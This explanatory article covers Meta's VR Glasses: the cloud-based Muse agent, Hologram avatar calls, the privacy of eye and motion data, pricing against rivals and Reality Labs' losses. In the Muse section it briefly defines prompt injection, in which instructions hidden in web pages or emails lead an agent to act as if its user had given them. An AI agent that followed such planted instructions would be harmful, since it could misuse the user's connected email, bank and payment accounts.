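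Muse runs on a private virtual machine in the cloud, according to *Meta's Smart Glasses Are Getting Its 'Muse' AI Agent* (Heaney, 2026). A virtual machine is a computer that exists as software on a larger server. Muse's machine keeps its files and goes on working after the user closes the app. It has its own web browser, file storage, and a terminal for typing commands and running programs.

An AI model called Muse Spark works through each request step by step. It takes a step, such as opening a web page, and uses the result to choose the next one. It can also write and run code, give parts of the job to other agents (subagents) and schedule work for later. To plan a holiday, one subagent could compare flights while another looked for hotels, and a scheduled job could check the fare every morning.

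Meta says Muse can send emails, fill in forms, buy things from websites and make phone calls. It pays through Link, a service from the payments company Stripe that creates a single-use virtual card for each purchase, so Muse never receives the user's real card number. This protects the card details but would not stop Muse from buying the wrong thing.

Users can also connect Muse to their Google Workspace and bank accounts, as *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence* (2026) reported. The more accounts they connect, the more useful Muse becomes and the more harm a mistake can do. Agents that read web pages and emails are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in that text and the agent follows them as if they came from its user.

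Running Muse in the cloud suits a device with a small battery, because the puck would only have to send the request and show the answer while Meta's servers processed it. But the wearer would need an internet connection, so Muse would be little help on a flight without Wi-Fi.

### What Meta promised for the VR Glasses

Zuckerberg said at Connect that Meta will integrate Muse into the operating system of its VR products, according to *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*. The article paraphrases the remark and doesn't give a date or list any functions. The VR Glasses run that operating system, so they should get Muse, though possibly in an update after they go on sale.

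According to other coverage, the assistant on the glasses is Meta AI, the company's older assistant, which is already on Quest headsets and smart glasses. Both accounts could be right if the glasses launch with Meta AI and get Muse later. *Mark Zuckerberg predicts Muse will become a "personal superintelligence" for billions* (Fried, 2026) reported plans to put Muse on smart glasses and the Muse Charm but mentioned none for the VR Glasses. Meta's product page calls the Charm "the first device made for Muse".

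The names are easy to confuse because Meta also uses the Muse Spark model in Meta AI. UploadVR reported that the model would replace Llama 4, an older Meta model, in the Meta AI assistant on most of Meta's smart glasses. A device can therefore use a Muse model without offering the Muse agent. *Meta is working on making Muse its smart glasses assistant* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a leaked setting that would let smart-glasses owners choose Muse as their default assistant, which suggests that Meta treats Muse and Meta AI as separate products.

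Meta is building Muse into the operating system but does not appear to have specified how much the assistant will do on the VR Glasses. It might only control the device, for example by opening an app or lining up three virtual monitors. Quest headsets have had voice commands for opening apps for years, and a mistake is easy to undo. Muse might also act on the wearer's accounts, for example by sending an email or paying for a film. That requires access to private information, and some mistakes would be permanent.

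Meta has given more detailed examples for its smart glasses, such as logging meals and helping people buy products they see. People wear those glasses all day, including outdoors, so the examples are a poor guide to a device for films and desk work.

### Asking Muse for a film

Suppose a wearer asks for a *Star Wars* film in 3D. The table lists what would have to happen and how much of it Meta has shown.

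| Step | What has to happen | What Meta has shown |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the request | Microphones record it and software turns it into text | Voice conversations with Muse, but not on the VR Glasses |
| Find the film | Muse checks which services have it in 3D and which of them the wearer pays for | Muse can search websites on phones and the web |
| Pay, if necessary | Muse asks for approval and rents the film | Muse can buy from websites |
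| Open the film | The puck starts the right app at the right title | Disney+ has an app for the Quest, but reviewers have not described Muse opening it |
| Set up the screen | The device sizes the virtual screen and dims the room | Reviewers have not described Muse doing this |

Opening the film is the least certain step. Muse's browser runs on a server, but the film plays in an app on the puck, so finding the title in the browser does not start it in the glasses. Muse would need permission to send commands to the operating system, which integration with that system could provide. Disney would also have to make its Disney+ app accept a link to a particular film.

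For a request this simple, looking at the Disney+ icon and pinching might be just as fast. Muse would be more helpful with an open-ended request, such as one for a 3D film under two hours that suits a ten-year-old and costs nothing extra. Muse may not work with some services, however. Fried reported that Amazon does not allow Muse, but Amazon appeared in a list of shops, so this may not apply to Prime Video.

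### Hologram calls

Meta's Hologram feature generates a photorealistic likeness of the wearer for video calls. An ordinary video call is difficult in a VR device because the device covers part of the face and no camera films the wearer from the front. Apple's Vision Pro has a similar feature called Personas.

In a WhatsApp call, someone on an ordinary phone would see the wearer's Hologram on the phone's flat screen. Two people with VR Glasses would first see each other in a 3D window, according to *Hologram* (Heaney, 2026). Holograms can also appear life-size and full-body, as if the other person were standing in the room.

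The narrow field of view limits how much of a life-size Hologram the wearer can see at once. The picture extends about 33 degrees below the centre. A wearer whose eyes are 1.6 metres above the floor, looking straight ahead at the face of a Hologram of the same height, would have to place it about 2.5 metres away to see its feet as well, compared with about 1.4 metres on a Quest 3. At a normal talking distance, the wearer would see the head and upper body and have to look down for the rest.

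Pero (2026), in *Meta's Unnerving Holograms Might Just Break Your Brain*, described talking to a Meta employee's Hologram on the glasses. It was slightly low in resolution and looked too bright for the room, but it felt "almost" like someone was there. Bell (2026), in *Meta's new holographic avatars are here and they're surprisingly real*, considered the Holograms a notable improvement on Meta's earlier attempts, and Sutrich (2026), in *Meta's new holograms make Star Wars tech look old school*, was also impressed. All three tried a demonstration that Meta had set up, and a stranger's likeness is easier to accept than a friend's. When Pero and Heaney saw their own likenesses in the simpler version for smart glasses, both noticed flaws. Pero thought the smile was wrong and the eyes were too wide.

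That simpler version is for the Meta Ray-Ban Display, smart glasses with a small screen. The glasses cannot capture the wearer's face, so an AI model on Meta's servers generates the facial expressions from the voice alone. On the VR Glasses, the device's tracking also drives the Hologram, so the other person should see a silent smile if the sensors detect it.

### From Codec Avatars to a "2.5D" picture

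Hologram grew out of Codec Avatars, a research project that Meta first showed in 2019. A codec is a pair of programs that compress and restore data. Here, an encoder turns camera images of the face into a short list of numbers that describe its expression. The sender's device transmits the numbers, and a decoder on the other side uses them to redraw a detailed 3D face. This takes much less data than sending the 3D face itself.

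The early avatars required a scan in a laboratory rig with more than a hundred cameras. *Authentic Volumetric Avatars from a Phone Scan*, published by Meta's researchers in 2022, described a method that needed only a phone scan. A Meta representative told Pero that a full-body scan for Hologram takes several minutes with a phone camera. Someone scanning alone might have to prop up the phone and turn around in front of it.

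Heaney described the launch version, which will not be a full Codec Avatar, as a "2.5D" video stream with a slightly different picture for each eye. This gives the person depth and the right size, but only from the front, so a viewer who walked around them would not see the side or back of their head.

Even small movements could expose the difference. If the Hologram is 1.5 metres away, leaning 30 centimetres to one side changes the viewing angle by about 11 degrees, enough to show slightly more of one cheek on a real face. Pero found that moving around spoiled the illusion because the Hologram tended to turn with the viewer, as objects did in old PlayStation games. This would be expected of a front view that has to keep facing the viewer. Sitting still for a call should hide most of the problem.

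Meta plans to make Holograms fully 3D, so that people can view them from any side. They would then replace Meta's cartoon avatars as the standard way for people to appear in its VR software. Holograms are also due on the Quest 3 eventually, but that headset has no eye or face tracking, so it would have to estimate much of the wearer's expression from their voice.

Accounts differ on whether Holograms will show the whole body when the glasses launch in spring 2027. Heaney wrote that they will. Pero reported that Holograms will be available on the first day, but that it was unclear whether they would be full-body. Buyers can be fairly confident of having Holograms at launch, but less confident of having life-size, full-body ones.

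### What the sensors collect

The glasses need several kinds of sensor to follow the wearer and show the room.

| Sensor or data | Main uses | What else it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Four eye cameras | Selecting items, sharpening the picture where the wearer looks, moving a Hologram's eyes | What attracts attention, tiredness, some health conditions |
| Face tracking | A Hologram's expressions | Reactions to a film, an advert or another person |
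| Outward-facing cameras | Passthrough, hand and head tracking | The home, its contents and other people in it |
| Head and hand movement | Drawing the scene from the right position, gestures | Identity, height, some disabilities |
| Microphones | Calls, voice commands | Private conversations, including other people's |

The puck does the tracking, so processing "on the device" means processing in the puck. The puck could still send the results, such as the direction of the wearer's gaze, over the internet.

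Hologram calls must send data for the other person to see the likeness move. On the Ray-Ban Display, Meta's servers receive the wearer's voice and generate the video. If Meta uses the same arrangement for the VR Glasses, its servers will also need the tracking data from the wearer's face, at least during the call.

### What gaze and movement can reveal

Movement alone can identify people. In *Personal identifiability of user tracking data during observation of 360-degree VR video* (Miller, Herrera and colleagues, 2020), 511 people watched VR videos and answered questions about them. The researchers' software correctly identified 95% of them using less than five minutes of movement data per person.

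In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data* (2023), Nair, Guo and colleagues tested the same idea on 55,541 *Beat Saber* players. They trained software on about five minutes of each player's movements. It then identified the right player 94% of the time from 100 seconds of new data, and 73% of the time from ten seconds.

The software in both studies already had examples of each person's movements in the same activity. Recognising someone who has switched from a rhythm game to a film would probably be harder. But the *Beat Saber* result shows that removing a name from movement data may not make it anonymous.

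Eye movements can reveal more personal information. In *What Does Your Gaze Reveal About You?* (2020), Kröger, Lutz and Müller reviewed research linking eye-tracking data to age, gender, emotions, drug use, personality and sexual preferences. Many of these findings came from small experiments under controlled conditions, so they do not show that a company could reliably infer all of this about a particular customer. Simpler inferences are more realistic. For example, if someone looks at several horror posters before choosing a comedy, the device could record an interest in horror that the choice would not show.

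Realistic avatars can also leak information to the other people on a call. In *GAZEploit* (2024), Wang, Zhan and colleagues used video of Vision Pro Personas to work out what wearers were typing with their eyes on a virtual keyboard. In tests with 30 people, the method found the correct letters within five guesses 92% of the time in messages and 77% in passwords. Apple fixed the flaw by hiding the Persona while the wearer uses the virtual keyboard.

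Hologram could have the same weakness if its eyes closely copy the wearer's and the glasses allow typing by gaze. Surface Keyboard, where the wearer types with their fingers on a desk, would not expose text this way. The flaw has been public since 2024, so Meta can also use Apple's fix.

### What Meta says it does with the data

Meta says it does not use Muse data for advertising, as Heaney reported, but does use it to train future AI models unless the user opts out. The default matters because most people never change such settings.

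Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) calls the agent "secure" and "private". The virtual machine keeps each user's data separate, but Meta can still access the machine. In September, Meta said that by the end of the year it would offer a Confidential VM that even its staff could not access. Such a machine normally keeps its memory encrypted while it runs, so the server's operator cannot read it. This would better protect people who connect their email or bank, provided they know about the option and choose it.

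Fried also reported that Meta plans to use Private Processing, which protects data while Meta's servers process it. Meta announced the feature for its smart glasses, so VR Glasses owners can't count on it yet.

The choice of assistant on the VR Glasses could also affect advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to personalise adverts and posts from that December, initially excluding the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. A wearer who asked Meta AI for a film about hiking might therefore see adverts for boots. Under the policy Meta has described, the same request to Muse should not influence the adverts they see.

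None of this covers the eye, face and room data. Meta does not appear to have published a privacy policy specifically for the VR Glasses, so it is unclear whether raw images will stay in the puck, how long the device will keep gaze data, or whether Meta will use it for adverts or AI training. Meta has also not explained where it will store a Hologram scan or how an owner can delete it.

The best precedent is the Quest Pro, which also tracked the eyes and face. Meta said in its privacy notices that the headset would process the camera images itself and then delete them. Eye tracking was off by default, and apps needed the wearer's permission to use it. Similar rules would make sense for the VR Glasses, but leaving eye tracking off would be less practical because it is part of the main controls.

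Apple set a stricter standard with the Vision Pro, which shares with apps what the wearer selects with a pinch but not where the wearer is looking. Meta could do the same for ordinary menus and still let games request gaze data when they need it.

### Critics and regulators

Pero was uneasy about giving Meta a digital likeness because the company "isn't always the most responsible" with people's data. Pero pointed to a 2022 lawsuit in which Texas alleged that Facebook had used facial recognition on photos to collect people's facial data without proper consent. Meta settled in 2024 for $1.4 billion without admitting wrongdoing. In 2021, a court approved a $650 million settlement of a similar case in Illinois.

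Those cases concerned photo tagging, which differs from tracking a face to animate a likeness during a call, but they give people a reason to want specific promises before they scan themselves. Critics also worry about advertising. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, told the Financial Times in 2022 that eye-tracking data could help show whether people engage with an advert. Meta has not announced such a use for the VR Glasses.

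No regulator appears to have ruled on the glasses, which are still months from release. In the European Union, companies usually need explicit consent to use biometric data to identify someone. Pressing a button by looking at it may fall outside that rule, even though the same gaze data could identify the wearer. The EU's AI Act also bans most systems that infer emotions from biometric data at work or in schools. An employer could therefore give staff the glasses for virtual monitors, but generally could not use face tracking to judge whether employees were bored in meetings.

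Other people in the room have less control than the wearer. They never agreed to Meta's terms, and passthrough requires the cameras to film the room. Since 2025, Quest apps have been able to ask the wearer for access to the headset's camera images, and the VR Glasses run the same operating system. Anyone else in the room would have to rely on the wearer to refuse an app's request or take the glasses off.

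## Price, rivals and Meta's reasons for building it

At $1,299.99, Meta VR Glasses cost more than twice as much as a Quest 3 and about a third as much as a Vision Pro. Newcomers who need every accessory could pay about $250 more.

### What a buyer would pay

Meta does not appear to have published accessory prices for the glasses, so the best guide is what similar parts have cost. Meta has sold Touch Plus controllers for about $75 each. Zenni's prescription lenses for the Quest 3 start at about $50, and Meta charged about $50 for the Quest Pro's full light blockers. If those prices carried over, the totals would be roughly as follows.

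| Buyer | Extras | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Quest 3 owner who doesn't need prescription lenses | None | $1,300 |
| Newcomer who wants the whole Quest catalogue | Two controllers | $1,450 |
| Newcomer who also needs lenses and buys full light blockers | Two controllers, lenses, blockers | $1,550 |

Sales tax would add about $100 in many US states. Some shops will sell a bundle with controllers, which may cost less than buying the parts separately.

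The 128 GB of storage is small for the price. A two-hour film at 25 megabits a second takes about 22 GB, so the puck would hold perhaps four films alongside the operating system and a game or two. People who stream everything at home won't notice, but frequent flyers will probably want a memory card.

### How the price compares with other headsets

The figures for the first three devices below come from Heaney's comparison at the announcement. Samsung's price is from its October 2025 launch.

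| Device | US price | Storage | Pixels per eye | Field of view | Controllers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | $1,300 | 128 GB | 2412 × 2288 | 70° × 66° | No |
| Quest 3 | $600 | 512 GB | 2064 × 2208 | 110° × 96° | Yes |
| Steam Frame | $1,059 | 256 GB | 2160 × 2160 | 110° × 110° | Yes |
| Samsung Galaxy XR | $1,799 | 256 GB | 3552 × 3840 | 109° × 100° | No |
| Apple Vision Pro | About $3,700 | 256 GB | About 3660 × 3200 | About 100° across | No |

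Steam Frame is a headset from Valve, which runs the PC games store Steam. Its launch was due the day before Meta's keynote, according to *Meta Connect 2026*, the news guide to the event. It can run games itself or stream them wirelessly from a gaming PC. For someone who mainly plays VR games, it is a better buy than the glasses because it costs $240 less, comes with controllers and shows a much wider view. It is a weaker choice for films and desk work because, according to Heaney, it has LCD displays, no hand tracking, and low-resolution, black-and-white passthrough.

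Samsung's Galaxy XR and Apple's Vision Pro both have more pixels and a much wider view than Meta's glasses, but each weighs over 500 grams. The glasses have a little under half the Vision Pro's pixels. The Galaxy XR is the more awkward comparison for Meta because it costs only $500 more than the glasses, while the Vision Pro costs $2,400 more.

### How Xreal's Aura differs

The closest rival is Aura, which the Chinese company Xreal developed with Google and Qualcomm. It also connects by cable to a puck with a Snapdragon Reality Elite chip, and the glasses weigh less than 95 grams. Heaney wrote that the two devices offer buyers essentially the same thing.

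Xreal had not announced a price for its Aura glasses when Meta showed its own. Two weeks later, it priced the version with 256 GB of storage at $1,279, which is $20 less than Meta's glasses. A version with 512 GB and more memory costs $1,499 (Simons, 2026, *XREAL's first Android XR glasses are almost as expensive as a Galaxy*). At the launch on 28 October, Xreal temporarily cut the starting price to $1,099 and expected to begin shipping in mid-November (Sood, 2026, *XREAL Aura brings Android XR and Gemini to your eyes*). Buyers could therefore have the Aura several months before Meta's glasses go on sale.

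Aura differs from Meta's glasses mainly in its optics. Its lenses are transparent, so the wearer sees a coffee cup or a keyboard sharply and without camera delay. The room also shows through the dark parts of a film, though Aura can darken its lenses electrically to reduce this. Meta's opaque displays should do better with scenes that replace the room completely.

Aura's view is also smaller, at 70 degrees from corner to corner compared with 87. Sood gives its resolution as 1200p per eye. If that means the usual 1920 × 1200 pixels, the picture is about 61 degrees wide and 41 degrees high, a little over half the area of Meta's. Most of the lost area is height, which matters less for a widescreen film. The largest film picture would be 61 degrees wide on Aura and 70 on Meta's glasses, a fairly small difference. Sharpness is also close, at 32 pixels per degree for Aura and 38 for Meta's glasses,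 both calculated from corner to corner.

Meta's glasses have eye tracking and optional tracked controllers, which Heaney counts as advantages over Aura. Aura owners control it with hand gestures, voice or the puck's surface, which works as a trackpad. Mehta says Meta's puck has a trackpad too. Aura runs Android XR, Google's system for virtual, augmented and mixed reality (XR) devices, so it can open ordinary apps from the Google Play store and more than 150 made for XR. Aura's NBA app shows up to three basketball games at once to subscribers to the league's streaming service.

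Aura seems better suited to work, because a laptop connected by USB-C appears as a large virtual screen without extra software, and the wearer can see the real keyboard. Meta's glasses are better for VR games because they run the Quest catalogue. Aura comes in two sizes, which cover 60 to 66 and 66 to 72 millimetres. If those figures are the distance between the pupils, as their range suggests, neither size suits the many adults whose pupils are less than 60 millimetres apart.

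### Cheaper glasses, televisions and laptops

People who only want a private screen can spend much less on display glasses, which are see-through and plug into a phone, laptop or handheld console to show its picture. Xreal's One came out at $499 in late 2024, with a 1080p picture for each eye and a 50-degree diagonal view. Its screen is about 44 degrees wide, which is still cinema-sized. Such glasses have no puck or battery to charge, though they drain the phone's battery. They can't run VR games, show the room on video or place several apps around it.

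Display glasses give a passenger who watches two films on each flight most of what Meta advertises, for well under half the price. Meta's glasses would add a bigger picture, deeper blacks and the 3D catalogue.

At home the usual alternative is a television. In the United States, a basic 65-inch 4K set costs around $500, and a good OLED one costs close to the $1,300 price of Meta's glasses. A television doesn't need charging, and two people can watch it together, whereas they would need two pairs of glasses, for $2,600. But people can't take a television with them when they travel, and someone in a small flat may not have wall space for a screen that fills 60 degrees of their view.

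The glasses compare less favorably for work. A capable laptop costs about $1,000, and a portable second monitor costs between $100 and $200. The glasses can show three large screens in an airline seat, where a second monitor is impractical, but most people work at a desk far more often than on a plane.

### The argument over $1,300

The price can be defended by comparing the glasses with Apple's Vision Pro. Mehta's subheading put them at less than half the Vision Pro's price, and the actual figure is about 35%. They weigh a fraction as much, and their picture is about as sharp as the Vision Pro's and sharper than the Quest 3's. Aura's list price also suggests that Meta isn't charging much more than is usual for small, puck-powered glasses.

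The glasses cost less than a Vision Pro, but few people thought the Vision Pro was good value, so the lower price is little evidence that the glasses are. Pero liked the Quest because it was relatively affordable and still gave people the full VR experience. The glasses are more comfortable than the Quest and have a better picture, but they cost more.

Newton (2026) called the glasses "amazing" in *Can Muse make us forget the metaverse?*, a column for the technology newsletter Platformer. *Meta Bets Its Future on Muse as Zuckerberg Pitches Personal Superintelligence*, a summary of the column, adds that the glasses stayed comfortable and never overheated in a demonstration of about an hour, longer than the trials by Pero and TechRadar. However, it says questions remain about what VR is for.

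The glasses' value depends heavily on use. Over three years, the hardware would cost about $8 a film for someone who watched one on the glasses every week, which is less than a typical American cinema ticket, and $36 a film for someone who watched one a month. $1,300 is too much for a second screen used mainly on holidays. The price is easier to justify for someone who lives alone, travels often and already enjoys watching films in VR.

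### How earlier headsets sold

Sales of earlier headsets suggest that buyers care a great deal about price. In early 2023 a Meta executive told staff that the company had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets, The Verge reported. Most were the Quest 2, which launched at $299. By contrast, the research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped about 390,000 Vision Pros in 2024, the headset's first year.

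Meta has tried a higher price before. It launched the Quest Pro at $1,499.99 in October 2022, with work as a main selling point, and cut the price to $999.99 less than five months later. It had stopped selling the headset by early 2025. The Quest Pro is probably the most relevant precedent, because it was also a Meta headset that cost a similar amount and left the wearer's peripheral vision open.

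The Quest Pro's failure doesn't show that people would reject a light device with an excellent picture, because that headset weighed 722 grams and its displays were not much better than the Quest 2's. Herrera blames the Vision Pro's weak sales partly on its large frame, its weight and its cost, and Meta's glasses improve on all three. Their sales at $1,300 will show whether bulk or price was the bigger obstacle.

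Recent demand for VR headsets has been poor. Sutrich (2025), in *Smart glasses are eating VR's lunch*, described a possible sales record at Christmas 2024 followed by a much weaker year. Quest sales fell again in the third quarter of 2026, although the comparison with 2025 may exaggerate the drop. UploadVR reported that shops stocking up on Quest headsets for the holidays had raised sales in the same quarter of 2025.

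Forrester's *The Future Of Meta Is … Glasses*, which the research firm published when Meta launched the $299 Quest 3S in 2024, predicted that VR headsets would probably never become mainstream. Smart glasses have done better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, said it sold more than seven million in 2025. But smart glasses cost a few hundred dollars and work as ordinary spectacles or sunglasses, so their success is only weak evidence that people will buy a VR device with a similar shape.

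Some enthusiasts are interested in light VR devices. Heaney reported that the URXR One, another very light passthrough device with a cable, had raised $1.3 million on Kickstarter by late September. That is roughly the revenue Meta would get from selling 1,000 pairs of its glasses.

### What Reality Labs loses

Reality Labs is the Meta division that makes VR devices and smart glasses and researches augmented reality. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue was $443 million, down 6% from a year earlier, and its operating loss was $4.13 billion, according to Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026). Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, attributed the fall in revenue to the Quest and said growth in AI glasses had partly offset it.

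*Reality Labs Lost $4.62 Billion in Q2* (Whitfield, 2026) puts the division's losses between late 2020 and the middle of 2026 at about $88 billion. The latest quarter brings the total to about $92 billion. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026. It had lost $12.8 billion by the end of September, so the forecast implies another $5 billion to $6 billion in the last three months.

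VR headsets account for only part of Reality Labs' losses. UploadVR noted that, as of 2022, more than half of the division's spending went on developing augmented-reality glasses, a long-term investment in a product Meta had not yet put on sale.

Meta can afford the loss at Reality Labs, though less easily than before. Its apps, including Facebook and Instagram, made an operating profit of $17.1 billion in the third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese business site DoNews. The Reality Labs loss was about a quarter of that. The whole company's operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion (Meta, 2026). According to the headline of *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), billions in settlements and soaring AI spending put pressure on profit and cash. Meta's capital spending was $34.9 billion, more than eight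 times the Reality Labs loss.

The VR Glasses alone can't change these figures much. If Meta sold as many pairs in a year as IDC estimates Apple sold Vision Pros in 2024, it would take in about $500 million, slightly more than Reality Labs' revenue in one weak quarter. Meta expects the division's loss to shrink to about $15 billion in 2027, and most of that improvement will have to come from spending cuts.

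### Why Meta is still making VR devices

Zuckerberg said at Connect that he had expected VR and the metaverse, a network of shared virtual worlds, to reach the mass market before AI. AI arrived first, and he now thinks it "will be much bigger and more important", according to the summary of Newton's column. Meta has therefore shifted its focus to "building the best devices for personal superintelligence", meaning a very capable AI agent for each user.

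This explains Meta's wider plans better than it explains the VR Glasses. Huamani and Ortutay reported that Zuckerberg has long believed wearable AI will replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology. Smart glasses and the Muse Charm fit that vision because people can take them anywhere. The VR Glasses are meant to be used sitting down, and Meta has given few details of what Muse will do on them. The project also predates Muse by at least two years.

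A more convincing motive is Meta's desire to control its own platform. *Meta Connect 2026*, a report by the research firm Techsponential, described the company's renaming from Facebook to Meta as a bid to create a platform it could control. When the metaverse did not become that platform, Meta moved its investment to smart glasses. Meta's apps depend on phones, where Apple and Google set the rules. When Apple limited tracking across iPhone apps in 2021, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in revenue the following year. A popular device of its own would make Meta less vulnerable to such decisions.

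Zuckerberg also gave a simpler reason for the new shape, telling the Connect audience that "a lot of people are less interested in wearing a headset". Ryan Cairns, Meta's vice president of VR, said the device isn't called a Quest because it is "a different product for a different market". He placed it at the far end of a range of glasses that starts with audio-only models (Hayden, 2026, *What Meta VR Glasses Mean for the Future of Quest*). The audio-only Ray-Ban Meta Audio, priced at $349, was also new at Connect.

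Meta eventually wants to put virtual objects into glasses that people wear all day. Zuckerberg told investors in October that he still expects this to "come through VR first", but that Meta will spread out its investment and put AI ahead of it, as GamesRadar+'s *Don't hold your breath for a sequel to the Meta Quest 3* reported. The VR Glasses fit that plan well because they let Meta improve eye and hand control, and give developers a reason to build for it, while see-through displays are still small or expensive. The risk for buyers is that Meta treats the device as an intermediate step and loses interest once the next one is ready.

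### The next Quest

Meta has given differing accounts of its future headsets over the past year. In the leaked memo of December 2025, it promised that the next Quest would be a "large upgrade" (AR Insider, 2026). In July 2026 it said it was building "multiple next-generation headsets" (Hall, 2026). One of them was presumably the VR Glasses, so Meta was building at least one other.

On the October earnings call, Zuckerberg repeated the promise from Connect to release VR devices only for breakthroughs, and gave the VR Glasses as an example. This doesn't contradict the July statement, because Meta could be developing a Quest 4 and still decide not to sell it. But Zuckerberg's promise is newer and he makes the decision, so a routine upgrade to the Quest 3 looks unlikely.

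It is unclear how strict the test is. Zuckerberg called the glasses the first VR experience in a pair of glasses, but in 2019 Huawei sold the VR Glass, a 166-gram device that connected to a phone by cable. Meta's product is far more capable, with its own computer and full hand and eye tracking. If a large improvement on an existing idea counts as a breakthrough, a much better gaming headset might count too.

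Hayden concluded that the Quest "isn't dead, but it has been relegated", and noted that Meta has often changed direction, as when it dropped the well-known Oculus name in 2021. Current Quest owners are in a reasonable position for now, because the Quest 3 shares an operating system with the glasses and Meta therefore has a reason to keep updating both. The Quest 4 has no announced price or date, so someone who wants a gaming headset soon has little reason to wait for it when the Quest 3 and Steam Frame are already available.
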